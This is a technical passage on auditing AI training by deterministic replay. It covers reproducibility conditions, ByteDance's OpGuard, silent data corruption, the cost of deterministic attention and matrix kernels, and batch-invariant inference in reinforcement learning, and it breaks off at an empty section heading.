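AMD says that getting identical bits requires the same number of GPUs, parallel layout and library versions. Changing any of these can change the numbers, even with everything else fixed. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* page for its TAO toolkit specifies the same seed, data and hardware. Megatron has a deterministic mode, which Fixstars describes as a debugging aid.

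Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account in *OpGuard*, which describes a system for finding bugs in training runs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The table combines their conditions with AMD's.

| What to record | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Number of GPUs and parallel layout | Which numbers go into each subtotal |
| Micro-batch size and order | The order in which gradients accumulate |
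| Collective algorithm, protocol, network topology and the grouping of gradients into messages | The order of sums between GPUs |
| GPU model, driver, library versions and source code | Which kernels run, and how |
| Kernel settings, including deterministic options, autotuning and reduced-precision modes | The order of sums within a GPU, and the rounding |
| Random-number state on every GPU | Random choices made during training |
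| Position in the data | Which examples come next |
| Optimizer state and step counters | The size of each update |
| Restarts and changes of cluster size | Any of the above, partway through a run |

Large runs restart often. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. A replacement machine may sit elsewhere in the network, and NCCL may then build a different ring or tree. Zhou and colleagues traced one case of drifting losses to NCCL building a different tree on another type of machine. In another case, a naming clash reset the optimizer's step count to zero when training resumed from a checkpoint, and the resumed run diverged immediately.

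Deterministic settings may not cover every kernel. When AMD trained a small version of the language model DeepSeek-V4 with all of Primus's deterministic switches on, two groups of the model's own kernels still gave different results in the backward pass. AMD got repeatable results by replacing these and several other kernels, but that configuration needs so much memory that it works only on short texts. AMD also judged repeatability by comparing the printed losses of two runs, which is a weaker test than hashing the weights. TorchTitan's deterministic option can be set to issue a warning, instead of stopping, when an operation has no deterministic version, so an auditor would need to see the log as well as the settings.

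### Matching production runs bit for bit

Zhou and colleagues show that these controls can work on real training jobs. When ByteDance's engineers suspect a fault, they choose a reference run, such as one that uses an older version of the code or the same code again. They replay both runs from the same checkpoint, and OpGuard finds the first operation whose results differ.

The two programs may launch different kernels, so OpGuard compares them only at points that every correct version of the model must reach, such as the output of an attention block. A short trial run finds these points. During the replay, a small kernel before and after each operation uses XOR to reduce the operation's data to a 32-bit fingerprint, which records whether each bit position has an odd or even number of ones. Software then lines up the two lists of fingerprints, allowing for small differences in the order of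 operations, and reports the first mismatch. OpGuard fixes the random numbers, library kernels and order of collective sums, but not the timing of threads. If timing changes a result, the researchers count that as a bug.

By the time of publication, more than 15 engineering teams were using OpGuard, on jobs with up to 512 GPUs or other accelerators. It located the fault in all 20 production failures that engineers had escalated for diagnosis with it. One occurred in a run on about a thousand GPUs, where a warning appeared after 3,000 steps and experts searched for the cause for five days without finding it. The cause was a seven-year-old race condition in PyTorch's kernel for the gradient of a table lookup, which occasionally corrupted a few numbers. Diagnosing it with OpGuard took about 15 minutes by an engineer's estimate, which covers the time spent reading the results but not the replay.

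OpGuard pinpointed many more faults when it compared values exactly. When the researchers removed the determinism controls and accepted differences of up to 10^−5, it pinpointed only 10 of the 20 faults, and with a tolerance of 10^−3 it pinpointed seven. With the controls on, a new model or type of chip typically produces two to ten harmless mismatches, for example in unused padding, and engineers filter these mismatches out once.

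Fingerprinting every operation makes a run take about 1.8 to 1.95 times as long. The usual setting skips some trusted operations and takes about 1.25 to 1.45 times as long. Checking only the data that GPUs exchange adds about 1 per cent to the run time. These overheads hardly change between 8 and 512 accelerators.

An auditor could not rely on OpGuard's fingerprints, because XOR ignores order. Swapping two rows of a matrix leaves the fingerprint unchanged, and a dishonest trainer could design other changes that cancel out. An auditor can instead apply a cryptographic hash to the same data. OpGuard's evidence is still useful for audits because it shows that large production jobs can repeat bit for bit. Zhou and colleagues also cite PaLM, a Google language model with up to 540 billion parameters. Google built its training system so that resuming from any checkpoint gave bit-for-bit identical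 results.

### Replay on a smaller cluster

An auditor will rarely have as many GPUs as the trainer. Suppose the trainer used 1,024 copies of the model and the auditor has enough GPUs for only one. The auditor can process the 1,024 shares of each batch one after another, but a segment that took the trainer an hour then takes about 43 days. The auditor must also split the data into the same shares the trainer used, which OPEN-1B's data order makes possible.

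The auditor then has to add the gradients in the trainer's order. If the trainer used a balanced tree, this takes little memory, because the auditor can merge two subtotals as soon as both are complete and never holds more than ten subtotals and the current gradient. For a model with 8 billion weights, each FP32 gradient takes 32 gigabytes, so the total is about 350 gigabytes.

A ring is harder to imitate because its chunks start at different copies. In a chunk that started at copy 500, the gradients from copies 0 to 499 are added last, so the auditor has to store each of them separately until the others have been added. Over all the chunks, the auditor has to store about 512 full gradients, or 16 terabytes. The auditor could instead process every share twice and add the late contributions the second time, which roughly doubles the computation. These figures follow from the order of the additions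 in an idealized ring and tree. NCCL also splits each message among several channels, so the auditor would need to know the order within each one.

One GPU can similarly imitate tensor parallelism by computing the pieces of a matrix multiplication in turn and adding them in the original order, rounding where the trainer's GPUs rounded. Each piece must keep its original shape, because a library may use a different kernel for a different shape.

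In OpGuard's tensor-parallel simulator, every GPU carries out the whole calculation, although the program keeps the outward form of a divided one. The results match those of a single GPU bit for bit, so engineers can compare runs with different layouts. They do not match a normal tensor-parallel run, so an auditor could use this method only if the trainer had used it too and given up the benefit of dividing the work. Some newer kernels, developed for reinforcement learning, avoid this limitation by producing the same bits for different tensor-parallel sizes.

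In 12 of the 20 ByteDance cases, engineers replayed the job on fewer machines than it originally used. They ran both the suspect program and the reference this way, so these cases show that two small runs can match each other, but not that a small run can reproduce a large one bit for bit.

Another approach is to make the sum independent of the order in which the numbers are added. NVIDIA has a routine that groups numbers into three ranges by exponent, adds up each range separately, and gives the same result on every GPU architecture. The routine only covers sums within one GPU, so a trainer would need an equivalent for sums across machines.

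### Chips that make silent errors

Silent data corruption is an error in which faulty hardware returns a wrong answer without warning. It differs from rounding because a healthy chip of the same type would return the right bits from the same instructions, so even a perfect record cannot reproduce the wrong result.

Published rates of silent data corruption are similar. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's count of six interruptions from it in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours monitored at ByteDance, which the researchers traced to 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000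 GPUs. These figures are minimums because they include only the errors that someone noticed.

Testing GPUs before use misses many defective ones. In Zheng and colleagues' study of 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before use, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year of service. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of defective chips, partly because many faults appear only with particular data. OpGuard's continuous checks found 21 faulty machines that had passed the manufacturers' tests.

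Deterministic replay exposes these faults because it rules out other causes of a mismatch. Ma and colleagues first confirmed that 15 healthy machines gave identical bits. They then trained the same model on a healthy machine and a faulty one, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware. Zheng and colleagues apply this idea to whole clusters. They divide the copies of the model into two halves, give both the same batch, and compare hashes where one pipeline stage passes its results to the next. This adds 3 per cent to the running time and identifies the stage with the fault. They then replay that stage in more detail to find the first wrong result and the GPU that produced it.

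But a single replay may miss the fault. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and only one run went wrong. Among the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the share of replays that gave a wrong result ranged from 100% to one in 100 million.

An error in the original run is more awkward for an auditor, because the trainer's checkpoint then contains the error and healthy hardware will not reproduce it. At Lei and colleagues' rate, about one in every 200 one-hour segments on 10,000 GPUs would contain a new incident. The share of affected segments could be higher, because a faulty GPU may keep making errors for many segments before anyone notices.

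The auditor can rule out a fault in the audit's hardware by repeating the segment on other machines. If those runs match each other but not the record, either the trainer's hardware failed or the record is forged, and the size of the difference does not show which. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the largest error in a step's gradient ranged from about 10^−15 of the gradient's size on one faulty machine to 5 per cent on another. Some of the machines also produced clearly different weights while the loss stayed close to normal.

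The trainer can make such cases rarer by catching faults during the run. Lei and colleagues' system does this with quick checks on selected calculations, such as matrix multiplications. If a result looks suspicious, the system repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the bits of the two results. The system slowed training on around 10,000 GPUs by 0.86 per cent, and other methods later found only one incident it had missed. After a confirmed error, the trainer can remove the GPU and return to the last checkpoint from before the fault, so the final record contains only steps that healthy hardware can repeat.

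## Deterministic kernels for training and what they cost

A trainer who wants an auditor's hashes to match their own has to replace every kernel that contains a race. The replacements must be deterministic kernels, which add numbers in the same order on every run. These are usually slower, by an amount that depends on the operation, the hardware and how much work engineers have put into them.

### Three replacements for atomic addition

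Suppose several of a GPU's cores contribute to one total. A programmer can make the total repeatable in three ways.

The cores can take turns adding to one shared total, each waiting until the core before it in a fixed order has finished. This needs almost no extra memory or arithmetic, but the cores spend time waiting.

Each core can instead have its own buffer, an area of memory for its contributions. When all the cores have finished, a second kernel adds the buffers in a fixed order. No core waits for its turn, but the buffers take up memory, and the GPU spends time writing them and reading them back. The program must also assign each buffer the same share of the work on every run, because otherwise the buffers would hold sums of different numbers.

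Finally, the program can make a second pass over the data and assign each total to a single core. The cores then don't have to take turns or use buffers, but the second pass usually has to repeat some of the calculations of the first.

Fixing the order of additions adds little runtime to a plain sum, as in Shanmugavelu and colleagues' tests, but it can add much more to the backward pass of attention.

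### Attention's three gradients

Attention gives every position i in a text three lists of numbers: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The program scores each pair of positions by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, number by number, and adding the products. With d numbers in each list, the score is

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

The softmax function turns the scores for position i into proportions p_ij that add up to 1. The output for that position is a sum of all the values in those proportions:

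o_i = Σ_j p_ij v_j

In the backward pass, the program starts from the gradient g_i of each output and works out the gradients of the queries, keys and values:

dv_j = Σ_i p_ij g_i

dk_j = (1/√d) Σ_i e_ij q_i

dq_i = (1/√d) Σ_j e_ij k_j

where e_ij = p_ij (g_i · v_j − g_i · o_i) is the gradient of the score s_ij. The sums for values and keys run over all the queries, and the sum for queries runs over all the keys.

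FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, divides the keys and queries into tiles of neighbouring positions. Each core takes one tile of keys and the matching values, then works through the query tiles one at a time. That core computes every contribution to the gradients of its keys and values, so it can keep the running totals in its registers and add to them in a fixed order. The gradient of a query, however, needs contributions from every key tile, and these are spread across different cores. By default, the cores add their contributions atomically to a total in the GPU's main memory, which causes the race. Dividing the work by queries would keep the query gradients on one core, but the key and value gradients would then both need sums across cores.

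Programmers have tried all three replacements here. According to Qiang and colleagues, a tutorial kernel for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, computes the query gradients in a separate pass. A single pass needs five matrix multiplications for each pair of tiles: one for the scores, one for the products g_i · v_j, and one for each of the three gradients. Using two passes raises the number to seven, or 40 per cent more arithmetic, because both passes need the scores and the products. The GPU also has to read the keys and values again.

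FlashAttention-2 stores the contributions to the query gradients separately and adds them afterwards, which can take a lot of memory. For a text of 16,384 positions and 16 heads (versions of attention that run side by side in one layer) with 128 numbers per query, one FP32 copy of the query gradients takes up 134 megabytes. If the keys are split into 128 tiles of 128 keys, a separate copy for each tile would take up about 17 gigabytes for a single layer, although a kernel can use fewer buffers by collecting the contributions of several tiles in each. FlashAttention's documentation describes a deterministic backward pass that is "slightly slower and uses more memory", which fits this method.

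### Taking turns in FlashAttention-3

In the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a core that has computed its contribution to a query tile waits at a synchronization barrier until the cores with earlier key tiles have added theirs. Qiang and colleagues found that this mode lowered backward-pass throughput on NVIDIA's H800 GPUs by up to 37.9 per cent compared with atomic additions.

DASH, a January 2026 study, attributes most of the performance loss to a mismatch between the order in which cores do their work and the order in which they must add the results. The mismatch is worst with a causal mask, which most language models use so that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Every query tile then uses the first key tile, but only the last query tile uses the last key tile, so some cores have far less work than others.

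The researchers used a simple model to look for better schedules. In the model, n cores work through m heads, each with n key tiles and n query tiles. Computing one pair of tiles takes c units of time, and adding the result to the shared query gradient takes r units. The diagram below shows the model for n = 4, m = 2, c = 3 and r = 1. Each letter or dot is one unit of time, with C for computing, R for adding and a dot for waiting. Lower-case letters mark the second head.

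```
FlashAttention-3's order: first query tile first

Core 0  CCCRCCCRCCCRCCCRcccrcccrcccrcccr
Core 1  CCC.....RCCCRCCCRccc....rcccrcccr
Core 2  CCC..........RCCCRccc........rcccr
Core 3  CCC...............Rccc............r

Reversed order: last query tile first

Core 0  CCCRCCCRCCCRCCCRcccr
Core 1  CCC.RCCCRCCCRcccrcccr
Core 2  CCC..RCCCRcccrcccrcccr
Core 3  CCC...Rcccrcccrcccrcccr
```

In FlashAttention-3's order, core 3 has one pair of tiles to process in each head. It finishes computing the first at time 3, but cores 0, 1 and 2 must add to the same query gradient first, and they reach that query tile last. Core 3 therefore waits until time 18. The total time is

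T = m · n · (c + r) + (n − 1) · r = 2 · 4 · 4 + 3 · 1 = 35

The same formula gives the time for full attention, which has no mask. The causal mask therefore saves no time in this order, although it removes 12 of the 32 pairs of tiles.

Reversing the order helps because every core needs the last query tile, so they can all start there and add their results in quick succession. The cores with little to do then move on early and take the longer tasks of the second head. For an even number of heads, the time is

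T = m · (n + 1) · (c + r) / 2 + (n − 1) · r = 2 · 5 · 4 / 2 + 3 · 1 = 23

The best schedule also removes the short waits at the start:

T = m · (n + 1) · (c + r) / 2 = 2 · 5 · 4 / 2 = 20

No schedule can be faster in this model, because four cores have to share 20 pairs of tiles that take 4 units each. The best schedule combines the longest task with the shortest, the second longest with the second shortest, and so on, so every core processes five pairs. It also starts the cores on different query tiles, so two cores never need to add to the same gradient at once. Qiang and colleagues prove more generally that, for cores with equally long sequences of identical tasks, a fixed order of addition adds no time as long as no core has to wait for a step that comes later in another core's sequence.

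They warn that the model is a simplification for finding better schedules and does not accurately predict real execution times. For example, it assumes there is no delay in signaling to a core that its turn has come.

### What better schedules gained

Qiang and colleagues tested the schedules in BF16 on H800 GPUs, using 16,384 tokens in total, divided into sequences of 512 to 16,384 tokens. At best, the backward pass ran 1.28 times as fast as FlashAttention-3's deterministic one. If that speedup occurred in the same setting as the largest throughput loss from determinism, 37.9 per cent, the improved kernel would reach 0.621 × 1.28, or about 79 per cent, of the throughput with atomic additions.

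The best schedule in theory was not always the fastest in practice. For full attention on texts of 16,384 tokens, it was slightly slower than FlashAttention-3's own schedule. At that length, the work on one head is spread across 128 cores, which signal their turns through a shared cache. Each signal takes from about 200 to more than 500 clock cycles, depending on which part of the cache it passes through. For causal attention with 128 numbers per head, the best schedule needed about ten more registers per thread than the simple reversal. This pushed it over the GPU's limit, so some values were moved to much slower memory, and the simple reversal was faster. With 64 numbers per head, the best schedule was faster. The simple reversal gained little there because FlashAttention-3 already fills much of the waiting time with work from other heads.

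The researchers also timed the forward and backward passes of whole transformer blocks, the repeated units that contain attention and the other layers. The new schedules made blocks 2 to 10 per cent faster in three language models with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens per text, and about 4 per cent faster in image and other models that use full attention. These figures compare one deterministic version with another, so they do not show how much determinism slows training.

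To see how much variation the deterministic kernel removes, they ran the same backward pass ten times and recorded each run's largest deviation from a reference result. With atomic additions, this deviation averaged 2.4 × 10^−4 for full attention and 4.9 × 10^−4 for causal attention. With the deterministic kernel, it was exactly zero. The nonzero averages are close to 2^−12 and 2^−11, the gaps between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the ranges of roughly 0.03 to 0.06 and 0.06 to 0.125, respectively. This is consistent with totals that differ slightly in FP32 and then round to neighbouring BF16 numbers.

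### From a slower kernel to a slower run

A kernel that loses a fraction x of its throughput takes 1/(1 − x) times as long. A loss of 37.9 per cent therefore means a factor of 1/0.621, or 1.61. If the kernel normally takes up a fraction f of a training step, and everything else takes as long as before, the step takes

1 + f · (1/(1 − x) − 1)

times as long. With f = 0.15, this is 1 + 0.15 × 0.61, or about 1.09, so a kernel that takes 61 per cent longer lengthens the step by about 9 per cent. The increase would be 3 per cent if the kernel took up 5 per cent of the step, and 18 per cent if it took up 30 per cent.

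The 15 per cent is only an illustration. Attention takes a larger share of the step as texts get longer, because the number of query-key pairs grows with the square of the length, while most other work grows in proportion to it. The block measurements by Qiang and colleagues give a rough idea of the share for long texts. The new schedules made whole blocks about 5 per cent faster on average. If they made the backward pass of attention at most 1.28 times as fast, that pass must have taken at least 22 per cent of the block's time. Its share of a full training step would be lower, because a step also includes the optimizer and communication between GPUs.

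The formula also assumes that the work happens in sequence. GPUs often exchange some gradients while still computing others, and if the exchange takes longer than the computation, a slower kernel may not lengthen the step. But with pipeline parallelism, one slow stage can hold up the others.

In OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues replaced NCCL's all-reduce between machines with one that always combines the gradients in the same pairs. It took 1.13 times as long as NCCL's on two machines, 1.59 times on four and 3.54 times on six. The slowdown was largest on six because six is not a power of two, so the pairing leaves a remainder that needs extra exchanges one after another. The all-reduce on six machines took 2.8 seconds instead of 0.8. A training step without checkpoint hashing took about 22 seconds, so the extra 2 seconds made up roughly 9 per cent of the step. The machines had a relatively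 slow network connection, and the share could be different on a faster one.

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek (2026) describes deterministic kernels for much larger models in its V4 technical report. DeepSeek trained the larger of the two V4 models, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. The company wanted repeatable training so that it could find hardware faults, software bugs and the causes of sudden jumps in the loss. To make the model compute the same bits during training and in later use, it also made the kernels batch-invariant, which means that the result for one token does not depend on the rest of the batch.

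The first change was to V4's sparse attention, in which each query uses only some of the keys. Many queries can select the same key, and the kernel summed their contributions to the key and value gradients atomically, so the order of addition could vary between runs. DeepSeek gave each core its own buffer and added a final step that sums the buffers in a fixed order.

V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, and during the backward pass GPUs send data for individual tokens to one another. By default, cores on several GPUs write to the same buffer on the receiving GPU, and their positions in it are assigned during writing, so the order of the tokens varies. DeepSeek's program now fixes the token order on each sending GPU beforehand and keeps data from different senders in separate buffers.

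A small matrix multiplication in the connections between layers has an output only 24 numbers wide, so its kernel needs split-K when the batch is very small. The kernel now writes out the subtotals separately, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, because cuBLAS cannot guarantee batch invariance. It also stopped using split-K in most cases, and reports that after further optimization its kernels match or beat standard split-K in most major scenarios.

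DeepSeek also changed how GPUs add up the experts' gradients. The GPUs first exchange all the separate contributions, and each GPU then adds up its share in FP32, whereas a ring or tree reduction passes subtotals between GPUs. DeepSeek says it made the change for accuracy. The method could also make an audit easier, because each sum is computed on one GPU, which can add in a fixed order whatever route the data took through the network.

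Before this exchange, the GPUs round the gradients to BF16 to halve the amount of data. They round stochastically, meaning that they round each one up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. An auditor would have to reproduce these random choices exactly. Donaghy and colleagues consider stochastic rounding incompatible with identical bits unless a generator calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position.

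DeepSeek describes the overhead of its deterministic and batch-invariant kernels as "minimal" but gives no figure for a whole training run. That description could fit a slowdown of 1 per cent or 5 per cent. Still, the report shows that the developer of a very large model considered the overhead acceptable. The memory limits of AMD's deterministic V4 configuration suggest that the overhead depends heavily on how well engineers have optimized the kernels.

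### One order for every layout

Even when a kernel is deterministic, an autotuner can choose a setting that adds numbers in a different order. Yang and colleagues therefore changed Triton's compiler so that it can use the same balanced tree for a sum under every setting.

By default, each thread in a warp combines its subtotal with that of the thread 16 places away, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. The modified compiler reverses this sequence, so neighbours combine first and the distance doubles each time. It applies the same rule to the numbers within a thread and to the subtotals of different warps. The grouping of the additions then depends only on the positions of the numbers in the sum, not on how many threads or warps share the work.

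This restriction slows a kernel most when a sum extends over several warps, because they must wait for one another and exchange subtotals through shared memory. The compiler can avoid this by rearranging the data so that a single warp holds the whole sum. A fixed tree preserves the order of addition, which the rearrangement would change in an ordinary kernel, so the compiler can use whichever layout is fastest.

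Yang and colleagues tuned each kernel for speed twice, once with the fixed tree and once with the order left free. In 19 of 27 cases, the fixed-tree version finished within 10 per cent of the free-order version. On the H100, six of ten kernels were at least as fast with the fixed tree, and one was 42 per cent faster because the new layout suited it better. On the newer GB300, only one of 17 was faster with the fixed tree. The others reached 57 to 99 per cent of the free-order throughput, so the worst case took 1.75 times as long.

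These figures measure the overhead of keeping one order across all layouts. A trainer who fixes and records the layout can avoid this overhead, because the kernel can be deterministic with its original order. The researchers did not measure the effect on a complete training job.

Their matrix multiplication kernels, which reproduce cuBLAS's results bit for bit, reached 56 to 93 per cent of cuBLAS's speed for large multiplications on the GB300, depending on the type of layer. Kernels that PyTorch's compiler generated without any restriction on the order of operations reached only 61 to 88 per cent. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference between generated kernels and NVIDIA's highly optimized library, not from the fixed order.

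Yang and colleagues also combined each multiplication with the operation that follows it in a real model. The combined kernels ran at 95 to 168 per cent of the speed of cuBLAS followed by a separate kernel. But in that test, launching the kernels took up 82 per cent of the baseline's time, so most of the advantage came from launching one kernel instead of two.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells verifiable text generation, reports that its deterministic matrix multiplication kernels keep 95 to 98 per cent of cuBLAS's throughput on H100-class GPUs. The kernels use no atomic additions and combine subtotals in a fixed binary tree. The researchers ran a set of 1,000 prompts repeatedly through the complete system on two separate H100 machines, and all 10,000 runs gave matching hashes. They do not provide detailed timings to support the throughput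 figure, which does not cover the backward pass because the kernels are for text generation. Making text generation batch-invariant can reduce throughput much more, by about 61.5 per cent at first and 34 per cent after further work, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

### Deterministic modes in libraries

Most trainers would not write such kernels themselves. They would use the deterministic modes of existing libraries, which come with conditions.

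PyTorch's deterministic mode replaces operations with repeatable versions where they exist and stops with an error where they do not. Yang and colleagues explain that the guarantee applies to one release of PyTorch on one platform. The mode can also slow a program down indirectly, because PyTorch's compiler stops tuning the settings of its kernels for sums and, when its full search is on, uses the GPU maker's matrix multiplication instead of generating one that might be faster. The slowdown depends on which operations a model uses and how fast their replacements are, so a single figure for the mode would mean little.

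Intel's math library, oneMKL, gives bitwise identical results across runs only if the program, the number of threads and the set of processor instructions used stay the same. Yang and colleagues cite Intel's warning that fixing the instruction set can more than halve the library's speed. This is the largest slowdown among the library modes they describe, but it applies to CPUs, while most training runs on GPUs.

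The deterministic settings of PyTorch and TensorFlow, another neural-network library, also cover only some operations, as Alves and colleagues point out. New forms of attention tend to need their own deterministic versions. The GitHub user drisspg (2026), in *Deterministic backward for blocksparse impl*, added one to FlashAttention for block-sparse attention, which skips whole tiles. Here too the cores take turns adding to the query gradients. With full or causal attention, a core can work out its turn from the regular pattern of tiles, but with block-sparse attention the program has to supply the order. The change became part of FlashAttention in May 2026, so earlier versions lack it.

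Even complete coverage would give only determinism as Donaghy and colleagues define it, which is the same result each time on the same machine with the same software. A deterministic run can still produce different bits on another GPU model.

### Comparing the figures

The published figures have different baselines, and some compare two deterministic versions. Throughput percentages below 100 mean the deterministic version was slower.

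| Deterministic version | Hardware | Operation | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | H800 | Attention, backward | Same kernel with atomic additions | Up to 37.9% lower throughput (1.61 times as long) |
| DASH schedules | H800 | Attention, backward | FlashAttention-3, deterministic | Up to 1.28 times as fast |
| DASH schedules | H800 | Whole transformer block, language models | Same block with FlashAttention-3, deterministic | 2–10% faster |
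| Balanced tree in Triton | H100 and GB300 | Sums and similar reductions | Same compiler, free order | 19 of 27 within 10%; lowest throughput 57% |
| Kernels that match cuBLAS | GB300 | Large matrix multiplications | cuBLAS | 56–93% of throughput |
| EigenAI kernels | H100 class | Matrix multiplication for text generation | cuBLAS | 95–98% of throughput (company's claim) |
| DeepSeek-V4 kernels | Not specified for this claim | Training and text generation | Not specified | "Minimal" overhead |
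| OPEN-1B all-reduce | 16 to 48 H100s | Gradient sums between machines | NCCL | 1.13–3.54 times as long |
| OPEN-1B | 8 to 48 H100s | Whole training step | Standard PyTorch in BF16 | 5.2–6.8 times as long |

OPEN-1B is one of the few cases in which researchers measured the slowdown over complete training steps. On all 48 GPUs, standard PyTorch processed 1.136 million tokens per second, and the reproducible version processed 217,500. This gap is a poor estimate of the slowdown from determinism on one type of machine, because the kernels were also designed to produce identical bits on other GPUs and on CPUs. The two versions also used different number formats, since OPEN-1B did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit integers. In BF16, the reproducible kernels were 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on a single machine.

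Few studies have measured whole training runs at the scale of the largest models. Qiang and colleagues write that industry increasingly treats deterministic training as standard practice, and that their average gain of 5 per cent matches internal experience with thousands of GPUs. The internal comparison is again between a faster deterministic kernel and a slower one.

If the hardware and software stay fixed, the attention figures suggest that a training step would take between a few per cent and about 20 per cent longer with deterministic kernels, and longer still if the sums between machines also need a slower method. This estimate comes from separate measurements of individual operations. A trainer could test it by timing the same few hundred steps with and without deterministic kernels.

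## Re-running the text generation inside reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes much of its training data during the run, whereas pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, uses text that exists before the run starts. An auditor who re-runs reinforcement learning has to reproduce the model's text exactly or find another way to check it.

### A flipped token changes the training data

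In each step of reinforcement learning, a generation engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang, loads the model's latest weights and writes answers to a set of questions. A program or another model scores the answers. A separate training engine, such as Megatron or PyTorch's FSDP, then updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To write an answer, the model computes a score for every possible next token, the engine picks a token, and the model repeats this with the token added to the text. The engine can be set to always pick the highest-scoring token, but in reinforcement learning it normally picks at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, to get several different answers to each question. With either method, a rounding difference occasionally changes which token it picks.

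Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always picking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

After one flip, the rest of the answer usually changes too, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one at a time and then in batches of varying size. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens before first differing. After that, most differed again almost immediately.

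In pretraining, a rounding difference slightly changes the model's weights but not the data. In reinforcement learning, it can also change the data, and one changed answer can affect how much the others count. GRPO, a common training method, compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. Suppose four of eight answers are right and score 1, and the others score 0. Before any further scaling, the right answers count for +0.5 and the wrong ones for −0.5. If a flipped token makes one right answer wrong, the average drops to 0.375, so the remaining right answers count for +0.625 and the wrong ones for −0.375.

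In large runs, the two engines often work at the same time to keep all the GPUs busy. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that one training batch, or even a single answer, can then come from several versions of the weights. The trainer would also have to record which version produced each token.

### How server load changes the bits

The forward pass of a language model normally contains no races, so a generation engine that processes exactly the same batch twice gets the same bits. The batch is what varies:

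1. Requests arrive and finish at different times, so the number of texts that the server processes together keeps changing.
2. Each text contributes rows to the matrices, so their shapes change as well.
3. The library picks a kernel for each shape. With few rows, for example, it may use split-K or a smaller tensor-core instruction.
4. The sums for a given text then follow a different dependence tree. Their last bits change, later layers carry the difference forward, and sometimes a token flips.

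Thinking Machines showed the effect by multiplying a 2,048-row matrix by another matrix, then repeating the multiplication with only the first row. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The products in each sum mostly cancelled, but their absolute values added up to about 2 billion, so the largest difference was less than a millionth of that total.

A trainer sends all the requests in a reinforcement learning run, so in principle it could record every batch for the auditor to rebuild. The record would also need to include each text's row in the batch and how much of its prompt the server had already processed and stored. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the things that can change the result. If one answer ended a token early in the auditor's re-run, the later batches would differ too.

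Engineers can also standardize the batches. *CoRun* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pads batches to a fixed number of rows so that standard kernels receive inputs of repeatable shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape, and reports tests on replaying a single audited request. In batches of four, BlockLock added 5.4 to 6.9 per cent to the latency (waiting time) of standard vLLM, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it.

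### Batch-invariant kernels

If F is the output for a prompt x and random seed s, and B and B′ are any two states of the server, batch invariance means that

F(x, s; B) = F(x, s; B′)

with the model, hardware and software fixed. This is stricter than determinism, which only requires the same result when the whole batch is the same. Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant versions of the three kinds of operation in a forward pass that add up long lists of numbers.

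Normalization divides each row of numbers by the square root of the average of their squares, which requires one sum per row. The usual kernel assigns each row to one core but may split rows between cores when there are fewer rows than cores. The batch-invariant kernel never splits a row, so some cores stay idle when the batch is small.

For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines compiled one configuration, with a single tile size and tensor-core instruction and no split-K, and used it for every shape. The resulting kernel had about 20 per cent lower throughput than cuBLAS, and the gap was larger at very small batch sizes. When Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and cuBLAS at 527 trillion, a loss of 63 per cent. Thinking Machines had not optimized its kernel for newer hardware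 features that cuBLAS uses, so much of this gap may not be due to batch invariance.

Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because each text has only one new query at each step of generation, so a kernel often has to split the sum over earlier positions to use the whole GPU. The usual kernel sets the number of parts according to the load. It might split 1,000 positions into four parts of 250 when the server is lightly loaded, and into fewer, longer parts when it is busy. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the length of the parts. With a length of 256, the 1,000 positions always form three parts of 256 and one of 232.

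The engine also stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and the boundary between cached and new tokens can change how the attention computation is divided. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 positions, with 80 positions in the cache and 48 new ones. Processing the two groups separately takes three blocks for the first and two for the second, while processing all 128 positions together takes only four. Thinking Machines avoids this difference by putting the new keys and values in the cache before the attention kernel starts.

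SGLang's deterministic mode builds on these kernels. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, the developers describe how they also changed the way the engine divides long prompts, so that it never cuts through one of the fixed parts. To make random draws repeatable, they add noise to the scores and pick the largest result. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting for how varied the text should be, the engine picks the token with the largest

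z_i / T + n_i, where n_i = −log(−log u_i)

and u_i is a number between 0 and 1 that the engine computes from the request's seed. This picks each token with the same probability as an ordinary random draw, but the same scores and seed always give the same token.

### What the slowdown figures measure

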